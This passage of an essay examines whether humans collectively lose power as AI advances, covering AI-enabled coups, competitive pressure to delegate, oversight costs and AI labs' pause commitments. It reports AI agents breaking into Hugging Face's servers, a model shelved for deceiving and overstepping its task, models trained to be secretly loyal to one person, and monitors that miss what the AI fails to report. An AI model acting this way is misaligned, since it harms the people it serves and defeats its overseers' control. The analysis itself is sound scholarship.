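If Read's standard is right and no AI system meets it, any fall in humanity's power is a fall in total power, and one real case would refute the view that the total is fixed. Hugging Face's few days without full control of its servers might be a small, temporary case. Gradual disempowerment in which no humans gained power would be a very large one.

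A more lenient standard for holding power supports the fixed-total view only if the new holders account for the whole loss. Suppose humans lose 60 units of power. Self-directing agents and companies that meet the standard gain 20, and the other 40 are lost to markets and procedures that nobody steers. The total has fallen by 40, even though AI systems gained power. To keep the total fixed, defenders of the view would have to count those markets and procedures as power-holders too, and they would then have little reason to exclude other forces that nobody steers, such as hurricanes.

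They could also reply that some people have the missing 40 units. This is a factual claim, so anyone who makes it has to identify those people.

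## Whether some people would gain after all

The people most likely to gain the power that others lose are those who own AI companies, run governments or command armies. If they gained all of it, humanity as a whole would lose no power. The opposing view is that rivalry would force them to hand their own decisions to AI too, leaving them with titles and incomes but little say over what happens.

### Coups, owners and scarce computers

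A coup has always needed many helpers who can refuse, such as officers to arrest the ministers and officials to go on collecting taxes. In 2025 Davidson and the researchers Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could do these jobs, which would let a very small group seize a country. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could train its models to be secretly loyal to that person, and the models would stay loyal wherever customers installed them. A few people could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons far better than anyone who might resist.

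A coup like this would have an obvious winner, because the officers' ability to refuse would pass to whoever instructed the machines. To guard against this danger, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that once AI can do the work of large research teams, developers should have controls that even a chief executive can't get around. But this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

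Owners could gain power without a coup. A company that replaces its staff with AI stops paying their wages, and the money goes to shareholders until competition lowers its prices. Ownership of the computers that run AI is also concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had records of, up from 40% in 2019, and that about three quarters of the total was in the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend less on population and more on chips, because a country with enough chips could run AI agents in place of a skilled workforce.

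Competition among people seems to guarantee that some of them will gain. Kulveit and colleagues write that people who resist the pressure to replace humans will eventually lose their positions to people who don't. So if a chief executive loses the job for refusing to delegate to AI, another person gets it.

### Winning a position without its choices

The new chief executive faces the same pressure to delegate as the old one, which is a problem for this argument. If nobody can keep the job without delegating, the new chief executive gains a salary but no real choice about whether to delegate.

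In 1958 the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described a similar process among farmers, which he called a treadmill. The first farmers to buy a better machine produce more cheaply and earn more. When others follow, crop prices fall, the early buyers lose their advantage, and many of those who never bought the machine have to sell their farms. The United States had 6.8 million farms in 1935 and about 1.9 million in 2022. Few of the remaining farmers could have chosen to farm as their grandparents did, even though they had much more land. But consumers gained because food became cheaper. Competition over AI might not help people in the same way if the economy came to produce mostly for machines.

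Hendrycks and colleagues describe how firms could become unable to stop using AI. A company first uses AI for emails and administration. Once its competitors do the same, business speeds up, and the company needs more AI to keep up. Managers who try to check the AI's work find they can't follow it. By then, switching the systems off would be like shutting down a power grid.

Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take. If students avoid accountancy for this reason, a firm that later wants to go back to human accountants might find too few of them, even if AI never became much better at the work.

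How quickly a careful firm falls behind depends on how much growth it gives up to be careful. Suppose two firms start with equal computing capacity. One spends everything on growth and doubles its capacity each year. The other spends a fixed fraction on checking its AI, and its growth rate is lower by the same fraction. If it spends one sixth on checks, it grows by 83% a year instead of 100%.

| Fraction the careful firm spends on checks | Its share of the two firms' capacity after 5 years | After 10 years |
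|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One sixth | 39% | 30% |
| One half | 19% | 5% |

One sixth is close to the share of computing power OpenAI was using for one kind of checking in August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimated that monitoring its models took about 20 units of computing power for every 100 units it monitored. A firm could sustain that for years, and might make up some of the loss by avoiding accidents. If people had to understand every decision the AI made, oversight could easily take more than half of a firm's resources, and the careful firm would soon be negligible next to its competitors. So the claim that competition displaces those who refuse to delegate depends partly on how many resources oversight takes, which better tools could reduce.

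### Whether the winners could choose otherwise

Mills's definition provides the same test for other supposed winners as for a minister, which is whether they could get a different outcome if they wanted one. A large income doesn't show that they could. A woman who owns half a company has a great deal of control over her own life, but she has little control over what the company does if every other policy would bankrupt it. Her case differs from the conflicts that interested Mills because the obstacle may be a market in which nobody is trying to stop her.

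Almost anyone can stop if they accept the consequences. A chief executive, for example, can always resign. The test is therefore useful only if it is about whether people could choose differently and still be in a position to choose next time. It also matters whether they could do so alone or only with others. Four companies may be able to slow down together even if none could do so alone without losing its position.

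People may also fail the test because they can't find out what the alternatives are. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II believed, wrongly, that Britain would keep France out of the coming war. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the movement of so many men, and the army went west. In 1925 a general from the army's railway section published a book arguing that the trains could have gone east. Whoever was right, the Kaiser had no way to check. A president whose AI systems planned everything the army did would be in much the same position when asking them if there was an alternative.

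### What firms and governments have managed to stop

OpenAI passed the test at least once in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It described the cost and delays to its research as great. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It had found high levels of deception in the model, which was also willing to go beyond its task without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). OpenAI had reason to want the model on sale, since it promised a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

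OpenAI could do this partly because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two smaller models the week before. About seven weeks later it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on its next top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which includes a section on deception. The episode is good evidence that a firm can refuse to release one model, but much weaker evidence about whether a firm could stop building new ones.

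In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped its safety research. One executive explained that promising this alone made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reports. Anthropic (2026) said it had put in place the safeguards its models had needed so far at reasonable cost, but that later ones might be impossible without collective action. For example, the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

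In July Anthropic wrote that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it added that this had not yet happened. Anthropic can still stop, but it has given up a promise that rivals might have relied on in deciding whether to stop too. It has partly replaced the promise with commitments that apply when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI may likewise adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One careless firm can lower every firm's standards if each firm's standards depend on the others'.

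The four biggest AI companies briefly looked as though they might act together on 12 September, when they all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). This supports Davidson's argument that the people at the top are few enough to agree on protecting their position. But slowing down was harder than agreeing to do so, because of competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would wait.

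American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, was a further obstacle. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a waiver from it. By 21 September the four companies faced a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026).

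Lawmakers can change a law, though, which they can't do to a market. If antitrust law stops the companies, Congress could get a different outcome by changing it, and Mills would have asked why it didn't. The American government can also influence a single firm. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026). To the extent that OpenAI complied, some control over the release passed from one group of humans, the company, to another, the officials.

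Firms and governments that use software rather than sell it have had mixed success in going back to working without it. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The next year its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered, and the company began recruiting people again, which it could do because plenty of people still knew how to do the job.

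The British Post Office had much more trouble replacing a system. Between 1999 and 2015 it prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches for theft and false accounting, relying on faulty accounting software called Horizon. It stopped the prosecutions but couldn't easily stop using Horizon. The High Court found in 2019 that the software had contained serious errors, and managers openly wanted a different system, but attempts to replace it ran late and branches were still using it in 2025. Horizon was far simpler than the systems that companies are now adopting.

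Inside OpenAI, people still make some of the most important decisions to stop an activity. When its monitoring software detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. The rule is sensible because it favours stopping when nobody is sure. But software decides which activity the staff look at, and OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Staff could then stop anything AI reported to them, but not problems it failed to report.

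### Winners who lose later

A group of people who gain power may not keep it. In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, al-Salih Ayyub, distrusted the emirs who led his army, so he bought large numbers of enslaved soldiers, called mamluks, who had no local families or estates and owed their position to him. He died in 1249, and the next year mamluks killed his son and heir and took power. Their successors ruled Egypt until 1517.

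Someone who seized power with AI would take a similar risk. They would have to trust the systems completely, and would have got rid of the officers and officials who might have noticed if the systems stopped obeying. A human takeover could therefore make an AI takeover easier. But a successful coup would be some evidence that the systems did obey, since they would have handed the country to the person who asked for it. The mamluks had ambitions of their own, whereas AI systems that reliably did what they were told might keep their master in power for life.

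Suppose a leader starts with 20 units of power and everyone else has 80. A coup gives the leader 70 and leaves the others with 30, so humans still have 100. The leader then lets AI systems run the state and finds that he can no longer correct them, which reduces his power to 10 and humanity's total to 40. Over the whole period, humans lose 60 units, and the leader ends up with half the power he started with. Someone who looked only at the coup would see power move from many people to one and miss the overall loss.

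The same could happen to a country. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss AI research in which AI systems design their own successors without any people involved. A government might start it because the first state to succeed could dominate the others for years. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. By comparison, before the first atomic test the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. If the leading state lost control of its AI systems, it would lose along with everyone else, and the final victory would go "to the AIs themselves".

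Such a government would have passed the test when it made the gamble, since it could have declined, though perhaps with serious consequences, but it would fail the test afterwards. Humanity would then have lost power because of a decision that identifiable people made, even if none of them gained from it in the end.

### Why the remedies differ

If a few people hold the power that others have lost, the remedy is to divide it. Elections and independent courts do this, and AI systems that refused illegal orders from anyone would too. But dividing power doesn't help much if the total is shrinking. For example, a government could give every citizen an equal share in the AI companies, and the income might be generous, but the citizens couldn't control the companies if competition still determined what the companies did.

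Restoring human roles helps counter the loss of humanity's total power. A country could require human judges, keep training accountants and pilots, and make sure that hospitals could run for a month without AI. But these measures don't by themselves divide power among people. Humans did these jobs in the Soviet Union, and they mostly had to do what the party wanted.

The two remedies can conflict. Antitrust law exists partly to stop a few firms from becoming too powerful, but it also makes it legally risky for AI companies to slow down together. An authority that could make every developer slow down would solve that problem, but anyone planning a coup would have a strong reason to seize it.

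OpenAI has said it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. These would not have to put one government in charge. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would hold, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They would rather have states deter one another from the most dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them. This would divide power between states without giving ordinary citizens any more of it.

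Some measures could both keep decisions about AI with people and prevent any single group from controlling them. For example, a court, a regulator and an elected assembly could each have the power to order a shutdown of an AI system. But each extra veto makes it harder to get anything done, as it did when Ana, Ben and Cleo required unanimity for every grant. A veto is also less useful if its holder is reluctant to use it, and a regulator might hesitate to shut down a system that kept the hospitals running.
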